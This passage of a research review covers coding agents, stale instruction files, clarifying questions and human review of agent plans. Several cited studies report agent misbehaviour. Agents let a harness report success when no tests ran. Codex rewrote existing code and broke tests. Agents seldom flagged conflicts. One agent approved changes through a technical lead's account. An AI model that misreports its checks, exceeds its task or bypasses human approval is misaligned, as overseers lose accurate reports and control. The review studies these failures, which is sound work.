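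Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 folder and file paths in the instruction files of 3,346 projects and estimate that 2.2% were wrong. Slightly more than half of these errors had been there from the start, for example because nobody ever created a planned folder. The researchers also followed paths that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time 2.6% became stale, and developers corrected or removed 61% of those, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The stale paths that remained had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended, which suggests that developers tend to either fix a path when they move the code or forget about it.

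Instruction files are mostly right about names and paths. Automated checks of those names and paths can't show whether a coding convention or a 30-minute limit is still correct, because that requires interpreting both the instruction and the code.

Another approach is to count how often people edit the files. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that 73.8% of AI configuration files in company repositories never changed after the first commit. Of the 441 repositories in the initial sample, 217 had such files, and the researchers reconstructed the history of 196. The count also includes files other than instruction files, such as definitions of specialized agents.

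Popular public projects edit their instruction files more often. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) examined one file from each of 100 such projects and found that 24 of the files had never changed. All 24 projects had kept changing their code, two of them with more than 1,500 further commits. An unedited file may still be accurate, since a line such as "Run tests: `pnpm test`" can stay true for years.

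Agents could update the documentation when they change the code, but they often don't. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. Many of these changes may not have needed an update, especially those that only reorganized code. The study has no comparable figure for human developers, and newer agents may behave differently.

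If the first change to a code file included documentation, a later pull request updated documentation along with that file within the next 90 days 48% of the time. If it didn't, the figure was 24%. The later update may have been about something else, but there is little sign that agents come back to add the missing documentation.

### Configuration smells

Programmers use the word "smell" for a feature of code that often indicates a problem. dos Santos and colleagues applied the idea to instruction files. They collected six smells from 14 advice articles and looked for them in their 100 files. They used simple counts to detect two of the smells and a language model to detect the other four, and one of the researchers reviewed the model's findings by hand.

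| Smell | What is wrong with the file | Files out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | repeats style rules that a linter already checks | 58 |
| Context bloat | has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | includes instructions that only a few tasks need | 29 |
| Init fossilization | has never changed since its first commit | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | contradicts itself | 16 |
| Blind reference | mentions another document without explaining its purpose | 14 |

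Only nine files had none of these. However, the catalog is based on advice rather than measured harm. McMillan's experiment, for example, found that file length, up to 500 lines, had no detectable effect on how well agents followed a rule.

Contradictions are a clearer problem. The file for Inkline, a library of interface components, tells agents to put new components in `packages/ui/components` in one place and in `packages/components` in another. This could easily happen when someone updates one line and overlooks the other. About 81% of the files with contradictions were at least 200 lines long, perhaps because developers add new lines without deleting old ones.

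### Keeping specifications or throwing them away

A team has to decide what to do with a specification once the agent has implemented it. Among the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, some kept a living spec, some kept a change record for each piece of work, and a few discarded their specs and relied on tests or an issue tracker to record the design. Most makers of spec-driven tools kept living specs, while users were divided.

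A living spec is the most useful kind to an agent because it's supposed to describe the software as it is now, but it's also the kind that can go out of date. A small change to one feature can make the specs of other features false, and one participant said such a change "might be related to 10 other features". If a spec names functions or classes, renaming one makes the spec wrong even if the software behaves the same.

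A change record doesn't have to match the current code, because it only states what somebody wanted at the time. But an agent that searches the repository for the idle limit may find the old record that set it to 30 minutes and take that for the current rule. Discarding the specs avoids this but leaves the next agent with only the code to go by.

In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, 81.5% of spec files had a single recorded commit. Neglect is only one possible explanation. Nobody is supposed to edit a change record, and OpenSpec's archived change records outnumbered its living specs by about three to one. OpenSpec also moves each record to a new folder when the work is done, and the dataset doesn't include a file's history from before a move, so the count leaves out any earlier edits. To prove that a spec is out of date, someone would have to show that the software's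 behavior changed and the spec didn't.

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a project in which Claude Code wrote a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation over 70 days, guided by 34 specification documents that had to be kept up to date. This system failed mainly when the specs were outdated. In one case, the document on combat still listed data fields that a redesign had replaced, so the agent calculated damage from the old fields. The code looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing.

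Keeping the documents current took one to two hours a week, which Vasilopoulos considered worthwhile. For example, agents used the specification for saving games in 74 sessions, and the project had no save-related bugs during that work. But this is one person's project, with no comparison to similar work done without the documents.

### What one outdated line costs

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) tested three outdated lines from real projects. One was in pyflow, a tool that analyzes Python code. Its AGENTS.md gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for running a group of tests, but in July 2026 the developers moved those tests to another folder. The researchers planted bugs in the code and asked Claude Code to fix them, with the line left as it was in some runs and corrected or deleted in others.

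When the file contained the outdated line, agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. The folder at that path no longer existed, so the command ran no tests. This was easy to miss because the agents had added a second command to shorten the output, and the harness then reported success. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests.

The agents usually recovered within a few steps. They fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, as often as with the corrected line, so an ordinary benchmark would show no harm. With the outdated line, Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run (7.8 instead of 5.8), but the researchers detected no difference for Claude Haiku 5.5.

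This is a small setback, but it recurs in every session that needs the tests. No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the study's 732 runs, including those for the other two projects. Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs, but they mentioned the problem in only 21 of their final replies and suggested correcting the file in none.

An outdated line did no harm when the task had nothing to do with it. In another project, the file gave the wrong location for some code that none of the tasks required, and no agent looked there in 84 runs. A team with little time should therefore check its test and build commands first, and correct any that are wrong rather than delete them. Without the test command, Sonnet needed as many steps as with the wrong one, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

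An outdated path eventually causes an error, but code that follows an outdated convention may run without one. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard that contradicted the existing code. For example, one stored money in whole cents and the other as decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document on every point of conflict, even when it required the worse method.

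The researchers then measured how often agents chose the better method. Agents chose it every time when given a correct standard, never when given an outdated standard that demanded the worse method, and 33% of the time when they had no standard, only code that used the better method. So a team that can't correct an outdated convention is better off deleting it. The 33% rate also shows that good examples in the code don't reliably teach an agent a convention.

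### Xu and Wu's one-sentence remedy

In October 2026, Xu and Wu published a more detailed experiment that also tested a remedy. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. The projects covered 16 kinds of conflict, such as whether to use `print` or `logging` for progress messages. For each kind, each option appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so that a model's preference for one option would not favor either the file or the code.

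The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. Each had to add a feature that involved four or five of these choices, and the request didn't mention conventions. Both agents did every project twice with the remedy and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

Without the remedy, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. In one reply, it assumed that the code was at fault, listing the existing modules that used `logging` and other older conventions and describing them as going against CLAUDE.md.

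Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The researchers then restored and ran the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 cases. In one project, Codex followed the file and replaced a data type called `Column` with plain text values, so the tests could no longer find `Column`.

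The remedy was one sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which the harness loads in every project. The sentence instructed the agent that when documentation and code disagree, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list every inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
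| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 81 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

This is a large effect for one added sentence, and it doesn't require anyone to find the outdated line first. It also supports the explanation that agents normally favor the file because it ranks as an instruction. The added sentence is an instruction too, and agents obey it by following the code.

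Besides cancelling the effect of the outdated file, the sentence telling agents to follow the existing conventions probably also makes them look for those conventions. In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents that had no standard followed the code's convention only a third of the time, compared with 91.4% here. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

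### When the code is the outdated side

In every project that Xu and Wu built, the file was out of date and the code was right. In real projects, the code can be what is out of date. Suppose a team decides to stop using a library and writes "Do not import MUI" in its instruction file while most of the code still imports it. An agent with the added sentence would see that the documentation and the code disagree, follow the code, and write more code that uses MUI.

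This example comes from a project in the study by Ghimire and Damian. The developers wrote in the project's file that they were "actively removing" MUI, a library of interface components. The code had 132 imports of the library when they wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study.

The researchers checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. For 33 of them, existing code already broke the rule on the day someone wrote it. For 26 of those 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Only four rules held at first and failed later. A conflict over this kind of rule therefore usually means that nobody has yet changed the code to follow the file, so giving precedence to the code would usually be wrong. However, the study covered only a few months, and more of the rules might go out of date over several years.

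In the experiment, all the existing code followed the same conventions. Nobody seems to have tested the sentence on a project in the middle of such a change. The result is hard to predict, because the code would contain both the old and the new way of doing things, and "the conventions used in the existing code" could mean either.

Specifications raise a similar problem. If the specification correctly states an idle limit of 30 minutes but an agent mistakenly sets it to 60 in the code, any agent that always trusts the code will keep the mistake. The sentence refers to conventions, so an agent might not apply it to a time limit, but a user who adds the sentence can't be sure of that.

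A team can reduce the risk by describing the change in the file. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The MUI rule could become:

```
New code must not import MUI. About 70 older files still do.
Leave them alone unless the task is to replace them.
```

This version matches the current code, so the sentence no longer has a disagreement to resolve. It will need an update when the last old import is gone.

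Asking the agent to list inconsistencies is useful whether the file or the code is wrong. It made the most difference for Codex, which went from reporting conflicts in two runs to reporting them in all 80. A team midway through a migration could keep this request and leave out the rule to follow the code when the two conflict, although the experiment didn't test the two parts separately. The agent also provides the list only after it has written its code, and somebody has to read the list.

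### How to detect a mismatch

Programs can find some of these conflicts before an agent runs into them. The check that Treude and Baltes used needs only Git's search command. A team can run it automatically with every change to the code and get a warning when a name in the instruction file has disappeared from the code. The check can't detect a false sentence if every name in it still exists.

Vasilopoulos used a hook that runs at the start of each session. It has a list of which source files belong to which specification, and it looks through recent commits for source files that changed when their specification didn't. For the idle limit, the agent might see a warning like this invented one:

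```
app/sessions.py has changed, but specs/login.md has not.
Check the specification before relying on it.
```

The hook doesn't compare what the two files mean. It would give the same warning if someone had only tidied the code, and no warning if someone had changed the limit and corrected a spelling mistake in the specification at the same time.

A hash, a short code calculated from a text, works in a similar way. Changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. A tool can store the hash of `app/sessions.py` next to the requirement it implements and warn when the file's current hash differs. One tool maker interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues used hashes to tie specs to code. A hash check catches every edit to the file, including harmless ones, but it would miss a limit that someone overrides in a different file.

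Tests are better at detecting changes in behavior. A team can turn the acceptance criterion for the 30-minute limit into a test, which will fail as soon as anyone raises the limit to 60 but will still pass after changes that don't affect the limit. But each test covers only one behavior. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a change can pass all its own tests and still break a constraint in an older specification.

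An agent can also compare the documents with the code by reading both. Some participants in the same study scheduled such reviews, but the reviews were expensive and unreliable. One participant's command for checking the code against the specification worked only about half the time. Vague requirements make the comparison harder. If the specification doesn't state when the 30 minutes start, the reviewing agent may accept code that counts them from login.

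Most of these checks look for changes made after the document was written. But many of the errors Ghimire and Damian found were there from the beginning, which is a reason to also check a file on the day it is written.

### Which side is wrong?

Detecting a mismatch doesn't show whether to fix the code or the document. If the test for the 30-minute limit fails because the code now allows 60, an agent told to make all the tests pass could do so by restoring the 30-minute limit or by changing the test to expect 60.

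The project's history sometimes helps explain the mismatch. If the conflicting code is older than the rule, as with MUI, the rule is probably a goal that the team hasn't reached yet. If the code changed after the document, the cause could be either implementation drift or spec decay. Unless a commit message explains the change, someone has to ask the owner.

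## Can a document replace asking the user?

If the specification gives an idle limit of 30 minutes and the code allows 60, the agent can find out which is right by asking the owner. But the answer is lost when the session ends unless somebody writes it down. Documents and questions complement each other, and several recent experiments have tried to measure how much.

### What each one is good for

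A new session can reread a document, a colleague's agent can read the same text, and tests can check parts of it. The document is also available when its owner is asleep.

A conversation can reveal requirements that nobody thought to write down, such as whether typing counts as activity for an idle timeout. Neither the owner nor the agent could have written that requirement alone, because the owner had no reason to raise it and the agent couldn't know what the owner wanted.

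Asking has drawbacks too. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of paid freelance jobs, points out that clients may be unable to answer questions throughout a long project. A freelancer can also misunderstand an answer. An agent working overnight has to wait until morning or guess, and a user who gets many needless questions may read later ones less carefully.

### How much questions recovered in 2025

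Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, ran one of the first large tests of this. They used 500 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection in which human reviewers had confirmed that each issue contains enough information to solve it. Six models worked under three conditions:

- The agent got the full issue.
- The agent got only a short summary. Another model had written it, with instructions to leave out the details needed for a solution.
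- The agent got the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full issue and a list of the files to change.

With questions, the models reached between 54% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 89% (Claude Sonnet 4) of the score they achieved with the full issue. Every model did significantly better than without questions, and significantly worse than with the full text. These percentages overstate how much of the score lost by using a summary was restored by questions, because they also count issues that agents solved from the summary alone.

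The models also needed prompting to ask questions. In the third condition, the prompt told them that the user was holding back useful details and that they should ask for them. In a separate test, agents got either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. With a neutral prompt, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. When the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, Sonnet 4 still failed to ask about 18% of them, although it rarely asked about a complete issue.

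These models are now well behind the best ones. Newer agents may be more willing to ask, but any agent still has to notice a gap before it can ask about it.

The models' questions differed a lot. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, which took about four questions per issue. Qwen asked six and learned little more. Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details that somebody reporting a bug wouldn't know. An agent can usually find which file contains a function on its own, so it makes sense to ask the user what the function is supposed to do instead.

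### Which questions are worth asking

Later work tries to train agents to ask valuable questions, or to select questions by their value. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from the same 500 issues to see which omissions were associated with failure. On a sample of 700 rewritten issues, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Failure was most strongly associated with missing error messages and other missing details of what had gone wrong, though the estimates were too imprecise for a firm ranking. The ranking is also limited to bug reports, and someone who wants a new feature has no error message to share.

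The researchers then compared questions that could be answered from the full issue with questions that couldn't. A user can easily respond to "Share the stack trace" by copying the list of function calls that led to an error, but few users could answer "What is the middleware execution order?" As the number of questions grew, the share of answerable ones fell and the success rate levelled off.

They used these findings to train a small model whose only job was to ask questions before another model started coding. The small model earned less reward when it asked what the issue already stated, repeated stock questions, asked what the user couldn't know, or asked about details that rarely affected success. The test covered 250 shortened issues.

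| Who asked the questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It reached 88% of the score with the full issue, recovering 14.4 of the 19.2 points (75%) lost when the issue was incomplete. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions asked 2.5 questions per issue but solved only 24.4% of issues, so its questions barely helped.

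*CONTRA* (2026) judges a question by whether the answer would change what the program does. For each candidate question, it generates programs under alternative answers and runs them to compare their behavior. For the idle timeout, one program would count typing as activity and the other would not. A visitor who types for 31 minutes would stay signed in under the first and be signed out by the second, so the question is worth asking. If both programs behaved the same, the agent could choose either answer without asking. Across four coding agents, the method produced better questions than the alternatives it was compared with, and its developers have also made it into a plugin for Claude Code.

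The user still may not care about a difference in behavior, and a person or model has to think of the candidate question first.

### The simulated user already knows the answer

*Ambig-SWE* and *Asking What Matters* simulated the user with a language model that had the complete issue. Real users forget things, contradict themselves, often haven't decided what they want, and may confidently give wrong answers. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much an agent would gain from asking a real person.

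These studies may also understate the value of asking. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user replied "I don't have that information" to anything the issue didn't cover. *Asking What Matters* classed such questions as unanswerable and trained its model to avoid them. But a question that nobody has considered may be the most useful one an agent can ask a real owner, because it can reveal something the owner had overlooked.

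These studies measure how well an agent can reconstruct an existing document by questioning someone who has read it. That is a fair test of whether agents ask sensible questions and use the answers, but it can't show how often they would discover a requirement that nobody had written down, which is the main reason to ask the user.

Li and colleagues get somewhat closer to this. Their 100 tasks come from real jobs, each worth at least $4,000, on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They took the requirements from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers, so the list includes things the client hadn't put in the original request. However, a model with the finished list still plays the client who answers the agent's questions.

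### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Conversation is useful for finding out what the user wants. But models do worse when they learn the requirements gradually, as they would if the user kept talking to the agent while it was building.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. For example, the first message might ask for a function that suggests meeting times, and later messages would add, one by one, that meetings must end by 17:00 and that the earliest time should come first.

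Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. When the models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they scored 95.1% as well as with the original wording, so the splitting itself did not cause most of the drop. Much of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled.

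The models tended to offer a complete solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then built on that solution even after the user gave information that contradicted it.

Repeating the requirements at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged:

| How GPT-4o got the requirements | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
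| One piece at a time, then a recap of all of them | 76.6 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 |

In the second and third rows, the model has a full list of the requirements when it gives its final answer, but in the third row its context also contains the conversation and its own earlier mistakes. This is a good argument for collecting the results of a conversation in a document and for giving that document to a fresh session.

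The problem has shrunk but not disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. When a conversation goes wrong, the team recommends having the model summarize all the requests and starting a new chat from that summary. The user should read the summary first, because the summaries that Salle and colleagues studied often dropped instructions about how to work.

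Those tasks were short, and the models didn't have a coding agent's tools. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested full coding agents on 75 larger tasks. They simulated a user based on a common type of developer in real sessions, who sends short messages, criticizes the work and keeps adding requirements. The simulated user could also inspect the agent's files. With the complete specification from the start, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 48.0%. When the user revealed the requirements over several messages, they solved 26.7% and 24.7%, at two to four times the cost.

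About a third of the failure labels marked requirements from earlier messages that the agent had never implemented. A document with a checklist might prevent some of those failures, but it would help less with another third, which were ordinary programming mistakes. Around 12% of the labels marked requirements that the simulated user had failed to mention, so the comparison slightly understates how well conversation works.

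A user who answers more freely helps less than one might expect. Both models solved 29.3% of the tasks with a simpler simulated user, who gave the requirements when the agent asked and needed about half as many messages.

Stronger agents may need less conversation. *SWE-Together* (2026) reconstructed 109 tasks from recorded sessions with real users and found that stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections.

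The results suggest that the agent should find out as much as it can before it starts to build. They don't show that the user should have written a complete specification at the start, because in these experiments one already existed and the researchers chose how to reveal it. A user who hasn't thought about typing can't include it in the first message.

### Asking first, then writing the answers down

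Spec-driven tools generally ask the user first and then record the answers in a document. Spec Kit's clarification command, for example, writes the user's answers straight into the specification. Every later session can then read the result of a one-minute chat about typing, so the user can start the coding in a new session.

An agent can also interview the user before it drafts anything. Some practitioners who spoke to Agarwal and colleagues found that answering the agent's questions and correcting its draft clarified their own intentions. The draft also showed how the agent had understood them and what they had left undecided. One participant had agents write a specification, then read it, and described this as having "a productive conversation with them about what we're trying to achieve."

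A few participants found it a burden to put everything into words. One said that "considering those considerations in your mind is not enough". Although participants valued the questions, none described a tool that offers alternative designs or records the ones the user rejected. Such a tool could ask the owner to choose between a page that reports typing to the server and one that only warns the visitor after 29 minutes. Many people would find that choice easier than answering an open question about what counts as activity.

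These accounts show that an agent's questions can help people, but not how often.

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar sequence under controlled conditions, with a stricter kind of specification. Agents had to describe 189 small functions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical statements. Each specification needed a precondition, stating what inputs the function accepts, and a postcondition, stating what must be true of the result. For the meeting function, a postcondition might be that no suggested meeting overlaps an existing event.

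In the ordinary condition, a model translated the task description directly into Lean. In the other conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first asked a simulated developer up to three or up to ten questions, then wrote a clearer English description for a model to translate. The table shows how many of the resulting specifications were correct.

| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
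|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also asked the questions | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

The largest gain was 6.3 points, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.065). The losses when Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs aren't significant either, so they are no reason to avoid using one model for both. Allowing more questions didn't improve any of the four totals, although the agent asked about seven on average when it could ask ten.

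The result is modest, given that the simulated developer had the correct solution and its tests. This seems to be partly because information was lost after the agent obtained it. When Sonnet 4.6 worked from the clearer English description, fewer of its specifications were valid Lean (147 instead of 162 with three questions), but a slightly larger share of the valid ones was correct. The answers may have improved the description while making it harder to translate.

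A coding agent has to turn the user's answer into a sentence and then turn that sentence into code. Li and colleagues checked these steps separately. After the agent questioned the client, one copy of it built the software while another answered questions about what the client wanted. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on the questions and delivered software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. A task can fail because the agent misunderstood a single requirement or because it understood the requirements but wrote code with a bug.

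Among the nine models tested, those that explained the requirements better also built better software. This doesn't prove that better understanding led to the better software, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both tasks.

### Questions that nobody foresaw

In the real Upwork conversations, an early round of questions would probably have missed a good number of the requirements that came out later. On average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the recorded period, and the rest came out after that. The timestamps don't show when the freelancers began to build, so some of the late requirements may still have arrived before any code was written.

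A document can directly answer only the questions its writer foresaw. In the 72-person experiment, even people with the full template failed many of the hidden tests. If a document also gives reasons, an agent can sometimes infer answers to other questions. For example, the specification for the idle timeout doesn't say whether closing the browser should end the login session, but the owner's remark that many visitors use shared computers suggests that it should.

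In a harder case, the website later adds 45-minute training videos. The specification counts only clicks and typing as activity, so the site will treat a visitor who is watching as idle and sign them out before the video ends. An agent adding the videos may never ask the owner about this because the specification appears to settle it, but the owner answered the question about typing before there were any videos.

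The reason for the limit doesn't settle this case. A visitor watching a video shouldn't lose their place, but a video left playing on a shared computer after the visitor has gone is what the limit was meant to prevent. The owner has to decide which matters more.

If the owner isn't available, the agent can keep the existing limit and record that choice in the specification as an open question. Whoever reads the file next can at least see that the agent guessed. The owner may not have an opinion until they have been signed out halfway through a video themselves.

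## Do people catch mistakes when they review an agent's plan or specification?

If the agent drafts a plan first, the user can correct it before the agent writes any code. Many coding tools have a plan mode for this, in which the agent can read the project but not change it.

### How plan modes work

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to delete accounts that nobody has used for a year. In plan mode, the agent first explores the code and asks questions. Then it presents a plan, such as this invented one:

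```
1. Find accounts with no order in the last 12 months.
2. Email each account holder a warning.
3. Delete the accounts 30 days after the email.
```

According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the agent can't modify files or run destructive commands at this stage. The agent described in xAI's *plan mode* may edit only the plan file. The user then presses a key to approve the plan, request changes, comment on a line or quit. This review appears even if the user has told the tool to approve everything else automatically. Cursor's *Plan Mode* lets the user edit the plan directly as a Markdown file. According to Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, the agent can pause its research to let the user choose between options.

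In *what is plan mode* (2025), one developer reports hardly ever using Claude Code's plan mode because it kept asking for permission. Instead, the developer had the agent ask clarifying questions and worked out a Markdown file with it.

### Why check the plan first?

The plan above contains a mistake. The owner meant accounts that nobody had logged in to, but the agent's plan checks for purchases instead, so it would delete the account of someone who logs in every week just to read reviews. Correcting the plan takes a few words. Once the agent has implemented the plan, somebody has to correct the code and the tests too, and if the program has already run, customers have lost their accounts.

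Correcting a mistake in the plan presumably takes less work than correcting it in the code, but nobody appears to have measured the difference for coding agents. The difference may be small when an agent can rewrite the code in minutes and nothing has been released. Practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that planning saved them rework, but they were giving their impressions.

The argument also assumes that someone reads the plan and understands what it would do. The owner could easily approve "no order in the last 12 months" because it sounds like a sensible definition of an unused account.

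### Plausible plans are easy to trust

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. Its 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which wrote and then carried out a plan for each of six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging money or setting an alarm. Three of the six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action afterwards, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

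The table compares people who could only read the plan with people who could edit it. Neither group could intervene once the assistant had started. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5.

| Task | Readers who trusted the plan | Plan quality: original, after editing | Correct results: without editing, with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 89% | 2.0, 2.3 | 0%, 10% |
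| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 79% | 3.0, 2.9 | 78%, 66% |
| TV repair (flawed plan) | 90% | 3.0, 2.7 | 44%, 36% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 94% | 5.0, 4.3 | 95%, 75% |
| Flight booking (correct plan) | 87% | 5.0, 4.6 | 98%, 92% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 81% | 5.0, 4.7 | 6%, 3% |

On average, readers trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the correct ones (86% versus 87% of the time).

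The currency task shows why the mistakes were hard to see. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants had learned in a tutorial to split steps like this, but few got the right result. A plan that mentions both transactions looks complete to anyone who doesn't have that rule in mind.

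Editing significantly improved this plan but significantly worsened the plans for the TV repair and for all three tasks whose original plans were correct. The results changed significantly for only two tasks, improving for the currency exchange and getting worse for the alarm. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration.

Checking the assistant's actions helped with a different kind of mistake, one that reviewing the plan alone couldn't have prevented. The plan for the trip was correct, but the assistant often chose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. When people could check each action, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%.

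The participants were unfamiliar with the tasks, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model. A developer who has to maintain the code knows more about the project and has more to lose from a mistake. But a coding plan may be much longer than a plan for setting an alarm, and the person approving it doesn't always know how to program.

There seems to be no published count of how often users of coding tools edit or reject plans. In the experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, but the study had invited them to do so and paid a small bonus for good plans. The closest evidence from real projects is in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026), which found 85 plan files in 36,710 repositories. Only seven had changed after the first commit. Users may still have edited the other 78 before committing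 them, and the repositories wouldn't show rejected plans that nobody saved. One contributor to a single project also supplied 64 of the 85 files.

### Can a tool make people read more carefully?

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried making people answer questions about a plan before they gave their final verdict. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks and the drafts the AI had written from those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

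The group that looked for assumptions judged the plans most accurately, but its lead was statistically significant only over the what-if group, not over the people who clicked "Proceed". A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranks the four groups in the opposite order and also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors. One of the analyses may have counted right answers as wrong. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the experiment gives little reason to add such questions to a plan mode.

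Stating the agent's assumptions for reviewers doesn't clearly help them catch more mistakes either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a list of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The added confidence could make things worse, since people in the 72-person experiment already overestimated code that had passed their own tests.

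The way an agent's work is laid out can help reviewers catch some mistakes. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) had people review an agent's finished work either as a chat or as a workflow that showed how the steps were connected. In one task, the agent read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out old reviews before adding more. This mistake was hard to notice in the final result, but the workflow showed the missing connection. The workflow helped less when the agent mistook a fictional place for a real one in Europe.

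The plan for the online shop has both kinds of problem. A careful reader could notice from the steps alone that it sends a warning but never checks whether the customer then came back. But only someone who knows what the owner meant by "used" can see that orders are the wrong test.

### How closely do people read specifications?

Specifications have the same problem, with more text to read. The median Spec Kit specification in Agarwal and colleagues' sample has 1,286 words, and Böckeler found the toolkit's files tedious to review when she tried it.

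Of the 21 practitioners interviewed, seven read specifications in full, seven read them partly or skimmed them, and five left most of the reviewing to other agents. Among the 13 who used tools rather than making them, only three read everything. People who read in full typically worked in organizations where several people, such as a product manager and a senior engineer, reviewed specifications. So the difference may depend more on the workplace than on how careful each person is.

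Public repositories contain few signs that a second person reads specification files. In a study of 266 projects, 98.3% of these files had a single author. Most had only one recorded commit, so they could hardly have had two authors. But even among revised files, at most about one in eleven had more than one author.

Comments are better evidence of review. The researchers found 1,731 comments attached to particular lines of a specification, and bots wrote 68.5% of them. Of the 266 projects, 210 had no such comments. People wrote the other 545 comments, but most were replies in threads that someone else had started. Only 112 started a discussion, and these came from 31 projects.

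None of this shows how closely people read the specifications they write. A team may also discuss a document in a meeting or a chat, which leaves no trace on GitHub. Nor does a recorded approval prove that anyone read the document. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

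### What happens at an approval gate

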